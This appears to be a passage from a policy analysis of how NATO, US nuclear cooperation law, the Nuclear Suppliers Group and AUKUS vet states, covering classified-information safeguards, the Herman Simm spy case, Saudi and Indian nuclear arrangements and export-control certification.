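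The lack of clear criteria also encouraged governments to promise too much, because a candidate that did not know how much was enough had reason to accept every target it was offered. Romania accepted 84 planning goals. By March 2001 it had fully implemented 9, partly implemented 61, and postponed the other 14 until after 2004. The goals a government accepts are therefore weak evidence of its commitment. The share it carries out is better evidence, although Romania's shortfall came at least partly from a lack of money.

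When a member objects, candidates also have no formal finding that they qualify for membership. Even if a government completes its whole annual programme under the Membership Action Plan, the allies can still reply that the time is not right.

Countries can join NATO without a Membership Action Plan, and those that take part in one may wait many years for membership. According to NATO's *Membership Action Plan (MAP)*, eleven countries have joined after taking part in the plan. Montenegro took seven and a half years and North Macedonia almost 21. Bosnia and Herzegovina, which the allies invited into the plan in 2010, is still taking part. Finland and Sweden joined without one.

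Simon proposed a compromise for the round of enlargement then approaching. The allies would use performance under the plan to decide whom to invite, but the date of entry would depend on completing specific core requirements from each of the five chapters. The allies would have kept the political choice, and each invited country would have known exactly what it still had to do.

His main reason was the record of the three countries that joined in 1999, before the plan existed. Their capacity for defence planning had not improved noticeably since entry and in some cases had declined. NATO had criticised relations between Poland's civilian leaders and its generals before accession but ignored them afterwards, and those relations then got worse. Hungary had filled only 41 of the 59 posts that NATO gave it in its southern commands. These problems arose partly because new members came under less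 pressure after joining and lost access to important assistance programmes.

### How NATO checks that a state can keep secrets

Existing members can compensate for a new ally's weak army for some years, but they cannot undo a leak of classified information. The 1995 Study on NATO Enlargement is therefore firmer about protecting information than about most other matters. It states that new members "must be able" to protect NATO information to alliance standards.

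NATO's detailed rules for protecting classified information are in its security policy, C-M(2002)49, and in more technical directives. They apply to four levels: Restricted, Confidential, Secret and, at the top, Cosmic Top Secret. The system has several parts, and an inspector can examine each one.

A state outside NATO signs a security agreement with the alliance before it receives classified documents. NATO members are parties to a separate agreement on the security of information, signed in Brussels on 6 March 1997, which the Membership Action Plan lists among the treaties that a new member is expected to join. Under this agreement, each government agrees to protect the information it receives, keep the classification that the originator gave it, and not pass it to outsiders without the originator's consent.

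The government must then appoint a **national security authority**, an office responsible for protecting NATO secrets throughout the country. This office turns NATO's rules into national instructions, inspects the ministries and military units that hold classified documents, and deals with NATO when something goes wrong. Without it, NATO would have to resolve problems separately with each ministry that holds its documents.

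**Personnel vetting** applies to anyone who needs access to information classified Confidential or higher. They must hold a security clearance and need the particular information for their work. The person's own government investigates whether they are loyal, trustworthy and reliable. It looks for such things as a criminal record, heavy debts, false statements and links to foreign intelligence services, and it repeats the investigation at intervals. NATO accepts the certificate that the national authorities issue without conducting a second investigation, so every member relies on the vetting of all the others.

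Documents move through **registries**, offices that log what arrives, who receives it, how many copies exist and when they are destroyed. A central registry receives the most sensitive papers and distributes them to smaller registries. An inspector can pick an entry in the log and ask to see either the document or the record of its destruction. Inspectors can check compliance with the rules on buildings, locks and guards just as directly.

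A computer network needs **accreditation** before it handles classified information, which means a designated authority has to confirm that its design, encryption and operating procedures give enough protection. Later changes to the system can require a new approval, because the original one covered only the system as it was at the time.

The NATO Office of Security, part of the alliance's headquarters staff, sends teams on survey visits. The teams compare national rules with NATO's, question the country's security authority, and inspect registries and other places where officials handle NATO documents. They visit a state outside the alliance before NATO releases classified information to it, and they continue to visit members after admission.

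The Membership Action Plan offers candidates courses on all these subjects, but it requires the safeguards only "upon accession", so a country can be invited before its system is complete. In 2001 Bulgaria still needed new laws on classified information. Simon also reported that the three countries admitted in 1999 still needed more trained staff in the offices that protect classified information. NATO can enforce the requirement because it can withhold documents from any state, member or not, that is not ready to protect them.

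Joining NATO does not give a state access to all of the alliance's classified information. A new member that wants access to ATOMAL information, the nuclear secrets that the United States and Britain share with their allies, has to join a further agreement with its own administrative rules. NATO's intelligence comes entirely from what individual members choose to contribute, so an ally that distrusts a new member can share less.

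### The EU's version

The EU protects its classified information under Council Decision 2013/488/EU, which also covers exchanges with states outside the EU, including candidates. The Council first decides that the EU needs to exchange information with a particular state. The EU then normally concludes a security of information agreement with that state, although a simpler administrative arrangement may be enough for documents at the lowest classification level. Even with an agreement in force, the security authorities on both sides must be satisfied that the recipient can protect what it receives, and the originator of a document must consent to its release.

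Assessment visits test whether the recipient's measures work. The visitors examine the rules and then the practice, especially in the registries and at the points where staff can use classified networks. They agree on the visit with the host beforehand, which gives the host time to prepare, so they learn little about how an office behaves on an ordinary day. They can still find problems that are hard to fix in a few weeks, such as an incomplete log or an unapproved network. The decision also provides for visits to member states' own authorities.

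NATO and the EU both decide whether to share secrets with a state separately from whether to admit it. A state can receive documents at a low classification level, show over several years that it protects them, and then receive more sensitive ones. This shows reviewers how the state handles real secrets, which they could not learn from reading its laws. But both organisations leave the vetting of individuals to those individuals' own governments.

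### Herman Simm

Estonia joined NATO in March 2004. On 19 September 2008 its police arrested Herman Simm, an official who had spied for Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, since 1995. Until November 2006 he headed the defence ministry's security department and served as Estonia's national security authority.

The Estonian Security Police's *Annual Review 2008* describes Simm's career in unusual detail. He spent almost 25 years in the Soviet police, or militia, and became a confidant of the KGB in 1985. After independence he rose to director general of the Estonian police, but lost that post in May 1995. An officer of Russia's SVR recruited him the same year. He moved to the defence ministry in August 1995, and on 29 November he received his first clearance, which gave him access to top-secret material until May 2008.

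He then ran the ministry's state-secrets service from 1996, its department for protecting state secrets from 2001, and the security department from June 2004. As the national security authority, he was responsible for exchanging secret information with NATO and the EU under the agreed rules, and for issuing certificates to Estonian officials who needed access to it. The Baltic Times' *Simm gets 12 years for treason* reports that he also signed agreements on protecting classified information with Estonia's partner countries. NATO's inspectors would normally have relied on officials in his position to explain how the Estonian system worked.

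The Security Police counted at least the following classified documents among those he had collected for the SVR:

| Origin | Restricted | Confidential | Secret | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonian state secrets | 4 | 1 | 19 | 24 |
| Foreign states and international organisations | 82 | 247 | 33 | 362 |

Simm also collected at least 2,908 documents that were only for internal use. HeraldNet's *Estonian official convicted of treason in spy case* (2009) reported the investigators' figure of nearly 3,000 documents, which makes the haul of secrets sound larger than it was. But the number is a poor guide to the damage. A classified 141-page NATO assessment, obtained by *Der Spiegel*, called him the most damaging spy in the alliance's history (RFE/RL, 2019). Some of the papers described how NATO installed, maintained, bought and used its encryption systems. The count also leaves out Simm's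 intimate knowledge of the alliance's security procedures, which Lobjakas pointed out in *Estonia, NATO Weigh Damage Done By Russian Mole* (2009).

A court convicted Simm of treason on 25 February 2009 and sentenced him to twelve and a half years in prison. It also ordered him to pay 20 million kroons (about €1.3 million) in damages. Investigators could prove that the SVR had paid him 1.3 million kroons (roughly €83,000) over thirteen years.

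A survey visit could have found every part of the Estonian system in order. The country had a security authority, cleared officials and offices for protecting state secrets. Even with these in place, Simm could spy because he had lawful access to what he took. Inspectors can check that a state vets its officials through a sound procedure, but not whether a particular official is loyal.

Better vetting might still have stopped him. His long service in the Soviet militia was known, as was his forced departure from the police a few months before he received his clearance. The Security Police list resentment over that departure among his motives, along with money and a wish for recognition. They found no sign that the SVR had blackmailed him. The most useful fact, his work for the KGB, was hard to discover because Estonia, unlike Latvia and Lithuania, had no surviving lists of KGB officers. A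 newly independent state also could not easily dismiss everyone who had served in Soviet institutions. NATO's reviewers could have asked what records were available to the Estonian investigators. That is easier to establish than whether the officials they cleared were loyal.

Estonia made the failure worse by having one office, Simm's, handle both the exchange of documents and the certificates that gave officials access to them. An inspector can see this overlap on an organisation chart and ask for a second agency to check the security authority's own staff. That would limit how much one person could reach without anyone else's approval, though it would not reveal a spy.

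Estonian counterintelligence uncovered Simm with help from partner services abroad. The police opened a criminal case on 26 May 2008, then watched him until September. He had met his handlers in at least 15 countries, often during business trips and holidays, so the Estonian services could not easily have followed the case alone. A candidate's ability to catch spies and its willingness to tell allies about them may matter to other members as much as the quality of its vetting, but both are hard to judge before the first serious case.

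Vetting also failed in the United States, an older member with far more money and experience than Estonia. The Security Police compare Simm with Aldrich Ames of the CIA and Robert Hanssen of the FBI, two counterintelligence officers who sold secrets to Moscow. Even a perfect review before admission would bring a candidate only up to the standard of the existing members. Admission also increases the number of people who can betray the alliance. The Security Police noted that both the volume of secrets and the number of people with access had grown considerably since Estonia joined international organisations. Reviewers could not have examined the officials whom Estonia cleared after it joined.

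## Nuclear trade: safeguards conditions and admission to the Nuclear Suppliers Group

NATO relies on its members to vet the people who may read its secrets, but countries that sell nuclear technology trust their customers less. Before they supply a reactor or its fuel, they usually expect the buyer to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, check what happens to its uranium and plutonium. Some sellers also want inspectors to be able to look for hidden facilities, and the United States has persuaded a few buyers to give up the most dangerous technologies.

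A state must meet these conditions to buy nuclear goods, even if it joins no institution. The main sellers coordinate their export rules through the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members consider many of the same factors when another state applies to join.

### Comprehensive safeguards and the Additional Protocol

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other party promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and must accept IAEA safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear activities, known as comprehensive or full-scope safeguards. The state reports how much nuclear material it has and where, and inspectors compare its reports with what they count and measure on site. If a government takes material out of a civilian plant to make a weapon, the two should no longer match.

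The method works for material inspectors know about. Routine inspections cover only places with declared nuclear material, so a government can keep those in order and build a weapons programme somewhere else. In the early 1990s it emerged that Iraq and North Korea had done secret nuclear work while belonging to the treaty. The IAEA can ask for a special inspection at other sites, but it has rarely done so, and North Korea refused one in 1993.

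The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a further agreement that a state can add to its safeguards. The Arms Control Association (2026), a Washington group that campaigns against the spread of nuclear weapons, describes what inspectors gain from it:

| | Comprehensive safeguards | With the Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Places | Sites with nuclear material | Also uranium mines, research laboratories and centrifuge workshops that hold none |
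| Information | The state's nuclear material and where it is | Also fuel research and relevant imports |
| Access within a site | Mainly where the material is | Any building, at short notice |
| Suspected secret work | Special inspections, rarely used | Access to undeclared locations, and environmental sampling over wide areas |

With comprehensive safeguards alone, inspectors can conclude that a state has not diverted the material it declared. The Additional Protocol also gives them grounds to judge whether the declaration was complete, but they can never rule out a well-hidden site.

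According to the Arms Control Association, 144 states and the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) have ratified an Additional Protocol. The NPT does not require one, and a government can stop applying it. Iran accepted the protocol under the 2015 nuclear deal and suspended it in 2021, three years after the United States left the deal.

### What US law asks of a buyer

American companies may sell reactors, nuclear fuel and other major nuclear goods only to countries that have a cooperation agreement with the United States. Section 123 of the US Atomic Energy Act sets nine criteria for these "123 agreements":

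1. Safeguards on the transferred material and equipment continue indefinitely.
2. A partner without nuclear weapons accepts full-scope IAEA safeguards.
3. The partner uses nothing it receives for nuclear weapons or any other military purpose.
4. The United States may demand its goods back if a partner without nuclear weapons sets off a nuclear device or breaks its safeguards agreement.
5. The partner asks for US consent before passing on material or classified data.
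6. It protects the material against theft and sabotage.
7. It asks for US consent before enriching or reprocessing the material.
8. It stores plutonium and highly enriched uranium only where the United States has agreed.
9. The same conditions apply to material and facilities that the partner produces with what it received.

A reviewer can check the second criterion before the agreement starts, because the IAEA knows whether a state has accepted full-scope safeguards. A reviewer can also partly check physical protection, for instance through the IAEA nuclear security missions that states may invite. Most of the other criteria are promises about goods the buyer doesn't yet have. The right to demand goods back is limited in practice, because a government could return unused fuel but its engineers would keep what they had learned.

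The president must send Congress a Nuclear Proliferation Assessment Statement, which explains how the agreement meets the nine criteria. The administration that negotiated the agreement also writes this assessment. Congress then has 90 days of continuous session, 30 for its foreign affairs committees and 60 for both houses, after which the agreement can take effect without a vote. Congress can block it by passing a joint resolution of disapproval, but if the president vetoes the resolution, overriding the veto takes a two-thirds majority in each house. The president can exempt an agreement from one of the criteria, but both houses must then approve the agreement.

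Since George W. Bush's presidency, the United States has also asked its partners for an Additional Protocol, although Section 123 does not mention one. Menton (2026), in *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard*, reports that only two current partners, Argentina and Brazil, lack it. These two countries inspect each other's nuclear sites under a regional arrangement that also involves the IAEA.

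### The gold standard

In a "gold standard" agreement, the buyer permanently renounces enrichment and reprocessing. Members of Congress often use the phrase for agreements that also require the Additional Protocol. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, from about 0.7% in natural uranium to the 5% or less that most power reactors need. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium to the roughly 90% that weapon designers prefer. Reprocessing separates plutonium from used reactor fuel, and plutonium can also be used in a bomb.

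A plant that makes reactor fuel does much of the work towards weapons material. Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units. By the standard formula, if the plant leaves 0.3% uranium-235 in its waste, the effort needed to produce one kilogram of 90% uranium is:

| Starting material | Work still needed | Share of the work already done |
|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium (0.7%) | 193 units | 0% |
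| Reactor fuel (5%) | 56 units | 71% |
| Uranium at 20% | 18 units | 90% |

If a country already has an enrichment plant, other states might have little time to react even if inspectors detect its government taking reactor-grade uranium for a bomb. A country without a plant would first have to build one, which takes years. Centrifuge plants are also easier to hide than reactors because they can be small and underground, and people trained in a declared plant could staff a secret one.

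The United Arab Emirates accepted the gold standard in its 2009 agreement. Menton counts 26 US agreements in force, and only those with the Emirates and Taiwan meet the standard, so the condition is less common than its name suggests. The Emirates also obtained a clause allowing them to seek a revision if the United States gives a neighbour more generous terms.

### Saudi Arabia's agreement

Saudi Arabia plans to build two large power reactors, and in 2023 its energy minister said it wanted to develop the entire nuclear fuel cycle, from uranium to finished fuel. In 2018 Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said the kingdom did not want a bomb but would quickly follow if Iran developed one. Saudi Arabia long relied on a Small Quantities Protocol, which reduces reporting and inspection for countries with little or no nuclear material, and accepted full comprehensive safeguards only in 2024, after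 repeated requests from the IAEA.

The United States and Saudi Arabia negotiated for more than a decade, and the talks repeatedly stalled over US demands that Saudi Arabia adopt the Additional Protocol and renounce enrichment and reprocessing. The Trump administration dropped both conditions. As a senator, Secretary of State Marco Rubio had co-written a bill that would have required them. The energy ministers signed the agreement in July 2026, and the administration sent it to Congress on 24 August.

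Instead of the Additional Protocol, Saudi Arabia accepted a bilateral safeguards agreement that the IAEA would carry out. Inspectors could enter "covered sites", which are those where Saudi Arabia cooperates with the United States. They would have to give 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they were already on site, and could take environmental samples. Saudi Arabia would give the agency a list of these sites, a description of each building and a ten-year plan for its fuel activities. The Arms Control Association reads the arrangement as excluding uranium mines that Saudi Arabia runs alone and giving inspectors no clear right to visit a suspected secret site. If a visit left inspectors' questions unanswered, the two governments would only have to consult the IAEA about what to do next.

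The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, considers the inspection terms satisfactory and has spoken of added layers of very stringent verification. He may well be right about the sites those terms cover. But the Additional Protocol was meant for sites a government has not declared, and those matter more in a country whose leader has talked of building a nuclear bomb.

The agreement also does not commit the United States to supply enrichment technology. The two countries would first spend two years studying whether enrichment makes commercial sense, and could then agree in writing to enrich uranium to 5%. A further study could lead to enrichment to 20%. One option is a "black box" plant, which Americans would build and run in Saudi Arabia without giving Saudi staff access to the centrifuges. Davenport (2026), in *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal*, notes that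 the US government has not explained how it would stop information leaking from such a plant or protect it in a war. She also cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Saudi Arabia could pursue enrichment alone or with another partner after ten years if the study's conclusion is negative. The details may be in two classified side letters.

The administration's own assessment also found that Saudi Arabia "currently lacks comprehensive export control and dual-use regulations". Export controls are national rules requiring permission to send sensitive goods, software or knowledge abroad. Without them, nuclear equipment could leave a country through a private company that broke no local law. Section 123 does not list export controls among its criteria, so the gap did not prevent signing.

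Supporters of the agreement argue that the alternative was a Saudi programme with Russian or Chinese reactors and weaker conditions. The Straits Times' *US announces nuclear power deal with Saudi Arabia* reports that Saudi officials have long made the same point. The argument has force because a buyer compares an American offer with its next-best one, and will accept strict conditions only if the American offer is much better. It is more convincing for reactors than for enrichment. Neither Russia nor China has supplied Saudi Arabia with enrichment technology, and Russia's state nuclear company likes to sell fuel for a reactor's whole life, so it has a reason not to help customers make their own. The Arms Control Association also doubts the commercial benefit, because the Bush administration predicted reactor sales when it negotiated its agreement with India, but no US company has sold India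 a reactor since 2008.

Other buyers may also ask for looser terms. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Saudi Nuclear Deal Would Set a Dangerous New Proliferation Precedent* suggests that the Emirates might seek a similar relaxation, which the clause in their own agreement would let them request. They might not get it, or want an enrichment plant if they did. But the United States would find it harder to ask the next buyer for a renunciation that it had not required of Saudi Arabia.

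In October two Democratic senators, Jeff Merkley and Ed Markey, introduced a resolution to block the US-Saudi nuclear agreement (Office of Senator Jeff Merkley, *Merkley, Markey Announce Joint Resolution of Disapproval on U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal*, 2026). On 1 December they expected a Senate vote within days (Zengerle, *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact*, 2026). *Trump's Saudi Civilian Nuclear Deal Faces A Key Senate Vote* (ETV Bharat, 2026), dated 4 December, said the vote would probably be close. The agreement was due to take effect after 14 December unless both houses voted against it, and congressional aides doubted that opponents could override a veto.

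Even then, trade might not begin soon. President Trump has said that the agreement depends on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognised Israel. That condition is not in the agreement and is unrelated to nuclear safety. AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) points out that the Congress elected in November, with Democratic majorities in both houses, could still obstruct the agreement after it takes effect. Congress did something similar with the China agreement, making export licences depend on certification that China was meeting certain nonproliferation conditions.

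### How the Nuclear Suppliers Group admits a state

The main nuclear exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group in response to India's 1974 test of a nuclear device, which used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had provided for peaceful use. They started meeting the next year and had agreed on common guidelines by 1978. The group now has 48 participating governments. Its guidelines are not legally binding, and each government applies them through its own export controls. The guidelines cover specialised nuclear items, such as reactors and fuel, and "dual-use" goods that also have ordinary industrial uses.

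Since 1992 the guidelines have required full-scope safeguards for supplying the specialised items to any state that the NPT does not recognise as a nuclear-weapon state. In 2011 the members added stricter terms for enrichment and reprocessing technology. The recipient should have an Additional Protocol in force or, until then, apply appropriate safeguards agreements that the IAEA's board has approved. The second option accommodated Argentina and Brazil. Washington could perhaps claim that Saudi Arabia's bilateral safeguards also qualify, since they too need the board's approval, but they cover much less of the country's programme.

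The group has good reason to want new members, because a supplier that ignores its guidelines can sell what members have refused to sell. Hibbs (2016), in *Toward a Nuclear Suppliers Group Policy*, cites one member's 2011 estimate that 110 countries could supply dual-use items on the group's lists, more than half of them outside the group.

A candidate state goes through no long formal review like the OECD's. The group's procedural arrangement lists factors for members to consider. The candidate should:

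- be able to supply items on the group's lists;
- follow the guidelines;
- enforce a legal system of export controls;
- belong to the NPT, a regional treaty that bans nuclear weapons or an equivalent agreement, and fully comply with it;
- support international efforts against the spread of weapons of mass destruction and the means to deliver them.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group usually first meets with the candidate and evaluates its export controls. After these discussions, some candidates have made changes that were in effect prerequisites for joining. All existing members must then agree to admit the state. Hibbs distinguishes factors, which members take into account, from criteria, which a candidate must meet. The group has never declared any of its factors compulsory, although most members satisfied most or all of them when they joined.

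### The exemption for India

India has never signed the NPT. It tested nuclear weapons again in 1998 and declared itself a nuclear power. The treaty recognises only states that tested before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states, so India could join only by giving up its arsenal. It could not accept full-scope safeguards while it kept that arsenal, so the 1992 condition effectively banned most nuclear trade with India.

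In 2005 the United States and India announced a plan for civil nuclear cooperation. Congress changed US law to permit it the following year, but the group's guidelines still did not. In September 2008, after heavy American lobbying, the group exempted India from the full-scope safeguards condition. Its statement listed the steps India had promised or already taken. India would separate its civilian nuclear facilities from its military ones, put the civilian ones under IAEA safeguards and sign an Additional Protocol for them. It would not sell enrichment or reprocessing technology to countries that lacked it. It would also bring its export controls into line with the group's, continue its voluntary halt to nuclear tests and support talks on a treaty to end production of fissile material for weapons.

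Several smaller members had wanted trade to stop automatically if India tested again. The final text provides only for consultations.

Supporters of the exemption argued that India was too large to ignore, had developed nuclear energy anyway and had suffered for decades under an unfair embargo. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *NSG Membership* (2011) argues instead that members should have held India at least to the obligations of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, and offered it less cooperation than they offered countries that had given up nuclear weapons. India kept its freedom to expand its arsenal, and its agreement with the United States included fuel supply guarantees that no non-nuclear-weapon state had ever been offered.

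India's Additional Protocol shows that a state can nominally meet a condition while accepting much weaker terms. The protocol came into force in 2014, but the Arms Control Association notes that critics consider it a weak version of the 1997 model. India did not have to adopt the whole model. It has an openly military nuclear programme, and inspectors cannot use its version of the protocol to search for undeclared military work.

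### India's bid for membership

In 2010 the United States said it would support Indian membership of the Nuclear Suppliers Group as well. The following year it circulated to members a confidential "thought paper", which The Hindu obtained. The paper proposed two ways to admit India even though it was not a party to the NPT. Members could rewrite the admission factors so that they would "accurately describe India's position", or accept that the existing factors were not mandatory and admit India by consensus, based on its behaviour and its support for nonproliferation.

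The first proposal would give candidates clear terms, but members would have written them after choosing the state they wanted to admit. The second fits the procedural arrangement as Hibbs explains it, but, as with NATO, a rejected candidate could not tell what it had to change. At the meeting where members began considering the paper, they also adopted the new rules on enrichment and reprocessing, which according to The Hindu barred sales of both technologies to India.

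India formally applied in May 2016, and Pakistan, which is also outside the NPT, applied about a week later. Members met in Seoul that June but reached no decision on either country, agreeing only to keep discussing how states outside the treaty might take part. China led the opposition, though several other governments also wanted agreed rules before considering individual applications. China proposed that members first settle non-discriminatory criteria for all states outside the NPT and only then discuss particular candidates.

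China's objection to admitting India in 2016 also served its interests, since it has a disputed border with India and close ties with Pakistan. Its objection therefore doesn't show how much it cared about the treaty. China had joined the consensus for the exemption in 2008, even though the same objection applied then. A defender of China's position could reply that allowing trade with India is a smaller concession than giving India a permanent say over the rules.

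Grossi, then an Argentine diplomat who had chaired the group until the Seoul meeting, was asked to look for a compromise, and in December 2016 he circulated a draft with nine commitments for any state outside the treaty. They included separating civilian from military facilities, declaring the civilian ones to the IAEA, having safeguards and an Additional Protocol for them, and not testing nuclear weapons. The commitments closely followed what India had done to obtain its exemption, and critics such as Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, objected that India could claim to have met them already. Pakistan could not make that claim, because it had no Additional Protocol and had not made the same formal separation.

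The commitments may still be reasonable, since Grossi may have chosen them as useful steps that a nuclear-armed state could realistically take. India's and Pakistan's records also differ, since a black-market network based in Pakistan sold nuclear technology abroad from the mid-1980s until 2003. But because admission requires consensus, India could block Pakistan indefinitely if it joined first. To prevent this, Grossi's draft would have had a new member from outside the NPT agree not to block the admission of another.

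The Carnegie Endowment's 2011 proposal was much more demanding, with fourteen conditions for any member outside the NPT. India would have had to refuse nuclear exports to non-nuclear-weapon states that lacked an Additional Protocol. It would also have had to ratify the treaty banning nuclear tests, although its ratification would have taken effect only once the United States and China had ratified too. The proposal acknowledges that existing members may not meet every condition, but defends asking more of a state that does not accept full-scope safeguards. India could reasonably find this higher standard hard to accept from governments that had not ratified the test ban.

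### The arguments over admitting India

The group exists to control supply, and India can produce much of what it controls. Supporters of Indian membership argue that a capable supplier is safer inside the group, where it would help write the guidelines and learn which buyers other members had refused. They can also point out that France, a founding member, did not join the NPT until 1992, and that the founders were prepared to include other suppliers outside the treaty.

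How much the group would gain by admitting India depends on whether India would follow the guidelines anyway, as it promised in 2008. Israel, which is also outside the NPT, has told the group that it follows them without taking part. If a state can commit itself from outside, membership adds information and a sense of ownership. These may be valuable, but they don't give the group full control over a new supplier.

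Opponents of India's admission worry about the states that gave up nuclear weapons partly in exchange for access to civilian technology. Those states accepted inspectors at every nuclear site, while India obtained the trade without doing so. Membership would also give India a say over the conditions those states must meet. Hibbs reports that several of them objected to the 2008 exemption at later NPT conferences. At a Carnegie workshop in 2015, though, some participants asked whether the damage would be real or only rhetorical. No state has left the NPT to follow India's example since 2008. Gradual damage would be harder to detect, because governments that refused an Additional Protocol or asked for their own exemptions might have done so without India's precedent.

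Hibbs objects mainly to deciding case by case, because it encourages members to argue about a candidate on grounds unrelated to export controls and allows powerful countries to put pressure on individual governments. He suggests that members agree on benchmarks for each factor. A candidate that could not satisfy a factor directly might then make commitments that came close enough. If members could not agree on an equivalent for an essential factor, such as NPT membership, the candidate would stay out. Benchmarks would make the process more consistent, but they could not resolve the members' disagreement over whether NPT membership is essential.

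India joined the three other main export-control groups between 2016 and 2018. These cover missiles, conventional arms and dual-use goods, and chemical and biological materials. China is not a member of any of them.

Ten years after the Seoul plenary, India is still not a member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In June 2026 Slovakia restated its "constructive approach" to Indian membership, according to India Gazette's *Slovakia reaffirms*. ETV Bharat's *Uranium From Australia Will Boost India's Nuclear Energy Plans* (2026) reports that Australia repeated its support at a summit in July, where the two countries also completed the arrangements for long-term exports of Australian uranium to India under IAEA safeguards.

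The 2008 exemption lets India buy reactor fuel, so the group's members gave it the most valuable benefit of membership before they began to consider admitting it. They can still offer status and a vote. India may want both, but it has less reason to make difficult concessions now than it had when it could not buy fuel.

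## Export-control alignment for AUKUS

Australia and Britain were founding members of AUKUS, the defence technology partnership they announced with the United States on 15 September 2021, but American companies still generally needed a licence to send them military technology. Their position was the opposite of India's, which gained access to nuclear trade without joining the group that regulates it. Congress was willing to lift most of the licensing requirement if Australia and Britain both had export controls comparable to those of the United States.

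### Why licences slowed the partners

The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) are the US State Department's rules for exporting anything on the US Munitions List. The list covers weapons, parts, software and technical data such as design drawings. The rules also control "defence services", such as helping a foreign firm to build or repair a listed item. An American company must register with the department and, unless an exemption applies, get its approval before it ships a part, emails a drawing or gives advice.

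After delivery, an Australian firm still needs US permission to transfer the item to a third country, or even to another firm in Australia. It may also need permission before employees with a second nationality can work on the item.

These rules are easier to follow when a country buys a finished radar than when engineers in three countries develop one together and constantly exchange drawings and test results. AUKUS is meant to provide Australia with nuclear-powered submarines and to develop other advanced weapons, such as hypersonic missiles. *In boost for AUKUS, US says Australia and UK export-controls comparable*, a wire report in The Fiji Times, called ITAR a hurdle to that cooperation. The United States signed treaties with Australia and the UK in 2007 to make defence trade easier. A commentary in The Strategist, an Australian defence-policy site, warned, citing that experience, that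 officials can stifle such reforms while they write the detailed rules.

### The bargain

Congress set its terms in a defence act that became law on 22 December 2023. The president had 120 days to determine whether each partner had implemented comparable export controls and a comparable exemption from its own licensing for American exports. If a partner met both conditions, the State Department had to exempt it immediately. If it did not, the president had to tell Congress which requirements the partner had missed and what the partner should do to meet them, and reassess the partner at least every 120 days.

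Candidates for NATO or the Nuclear Suppliers Group get no such clear answer. Congress also tied the exemption directly to technical clearance, with no separate admission decision. The United States kept the power to decide which goods the exemption would cover and which companies could use it.

Australia's parliament passed the Defence Trade Controls Amendment Act on 27 March 2024. The Australian Department of Defence's *Defence Trade Controls Amendment Act 2024* justifies it by the country's worsening strategic environment and the need to protect its partners' technology as well as its own. The act created three offences, which apply when someone does any of the following without a required permit:

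- supplies controlled technology to certain foreign people inside Australia, known as a "deemed export";
- passes on certain controlled goods or technology abroad after they have left Australia;
- provides certain services connected with military goods to foreigners abroad.

The maximum penalty is ten years in prison or a fine of A$825,000, according to PwC's *Reform of Australia's export control regime*. In return, Australia waived the permit requirement for most military and dual-use goods going to Britain and the United States. Exporters still have to notify the government before they use the waiver, according to the University of Newcastle's *Legislative background*.

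Britain eased its export controls mainly through a general licence, which lets approved users trade with the other two countries without applying each time. Both partners keep their own lists of goods that are still controlled individually.

The first finding was due in April 2024, but the White House delayed the decision, according to Radio Free Asia's *US approves AUKUS defense sharing deal* (2024). Meanwhile, the State Department published a draft exemption for comment. It certified both countries on 15 August, near the end of the next 120-day period, and the exemption took effect on 1 September.

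### What "comparable" was tested on

Congress took most of its requirements from an older section of US arms-export law, set out in the U.S. Code's *Control of arms exports and imports*. The second column lists what a reviewer could examine for each requirement.

| What the partner needed | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| US written approval before American items go to a third country | Law |
| Binding promises from all end users about use and onward transfer | Law, company records |
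| A procedure like a watchlist, and full cooperation with US law enforcement | Shared files, joint investigations |
| A list of controlled defence items | Law |
| Controls on technology sent by phone, fax or computer | Law, enforcement cases |
| Controls on giving unclassified defence information to foreign nationals | Law, enforcement cases |
| Penalties for violations | Law, actual sentences |
| Controls on military training | Law, enforcement cases |

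A reviewer could check most of this by reading statutes. The main exception is cooperation with law enforcement, which depends on what officials do when a case arises. Congress wanted the partners to have "implemented" their systems, but it set no minimum number of inspections, prosecutions or blocked shipments, and it did not make certification depend on how often American technology had leaked from either country. It also left out two parts of the older standard, on arms brokering and on cooperation with US intelligence agencies against illicit buyers.

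The finding on Australia rested largely on law rather than results. The amendments commenced 17 days after the certification, and the new offences did not apply until 1 March 2025, as Baker McKenzie's *Australian offences for new export controls regime commence 1 March 2025* (2025) explains. The State Department therefore certified Australia before anyone could have committed the new offences, when the new controls had no track record. It could still draw on Australia's record under the 2012 act that parliament was amending, and on decades of defence cooperation.

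The department was also under pressure to reach a positive finding. Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called the certification "long overdue". Because the department could expect criticism from Congress for further delay, it had little reason to wait for a year of enforcement data.

### Authorised users and excluded technologies

The exemption is in section 126.7 of ITAR. Under the US State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025), the final version of the rule, a transfer needs no licence if it meets these conditions:

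1. It takes place to or within the territory of the three countries.
2. Each party is an eligible, registered US exporter, a national government body or an authorised user.
3. The item is not on the Excluded Technologies List.
4. Its value is below the level at which the department must notify Congress, and the transfer does not involve making significant military equipment abroad.
5. The exporter includes the standard notice restricting where the item may go.

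An authorised user is an Australian or British company or other body that has signed compliance terms and has approval from both its own government and the State Department. The United States thus examines the recipient once instead of every shipment. This saves a great deal of work, but officials may not notice when an approved company sends something it shouldn't. The company still needs US permission for re-exports outside the three countries, including equipment it has made from American technical data.

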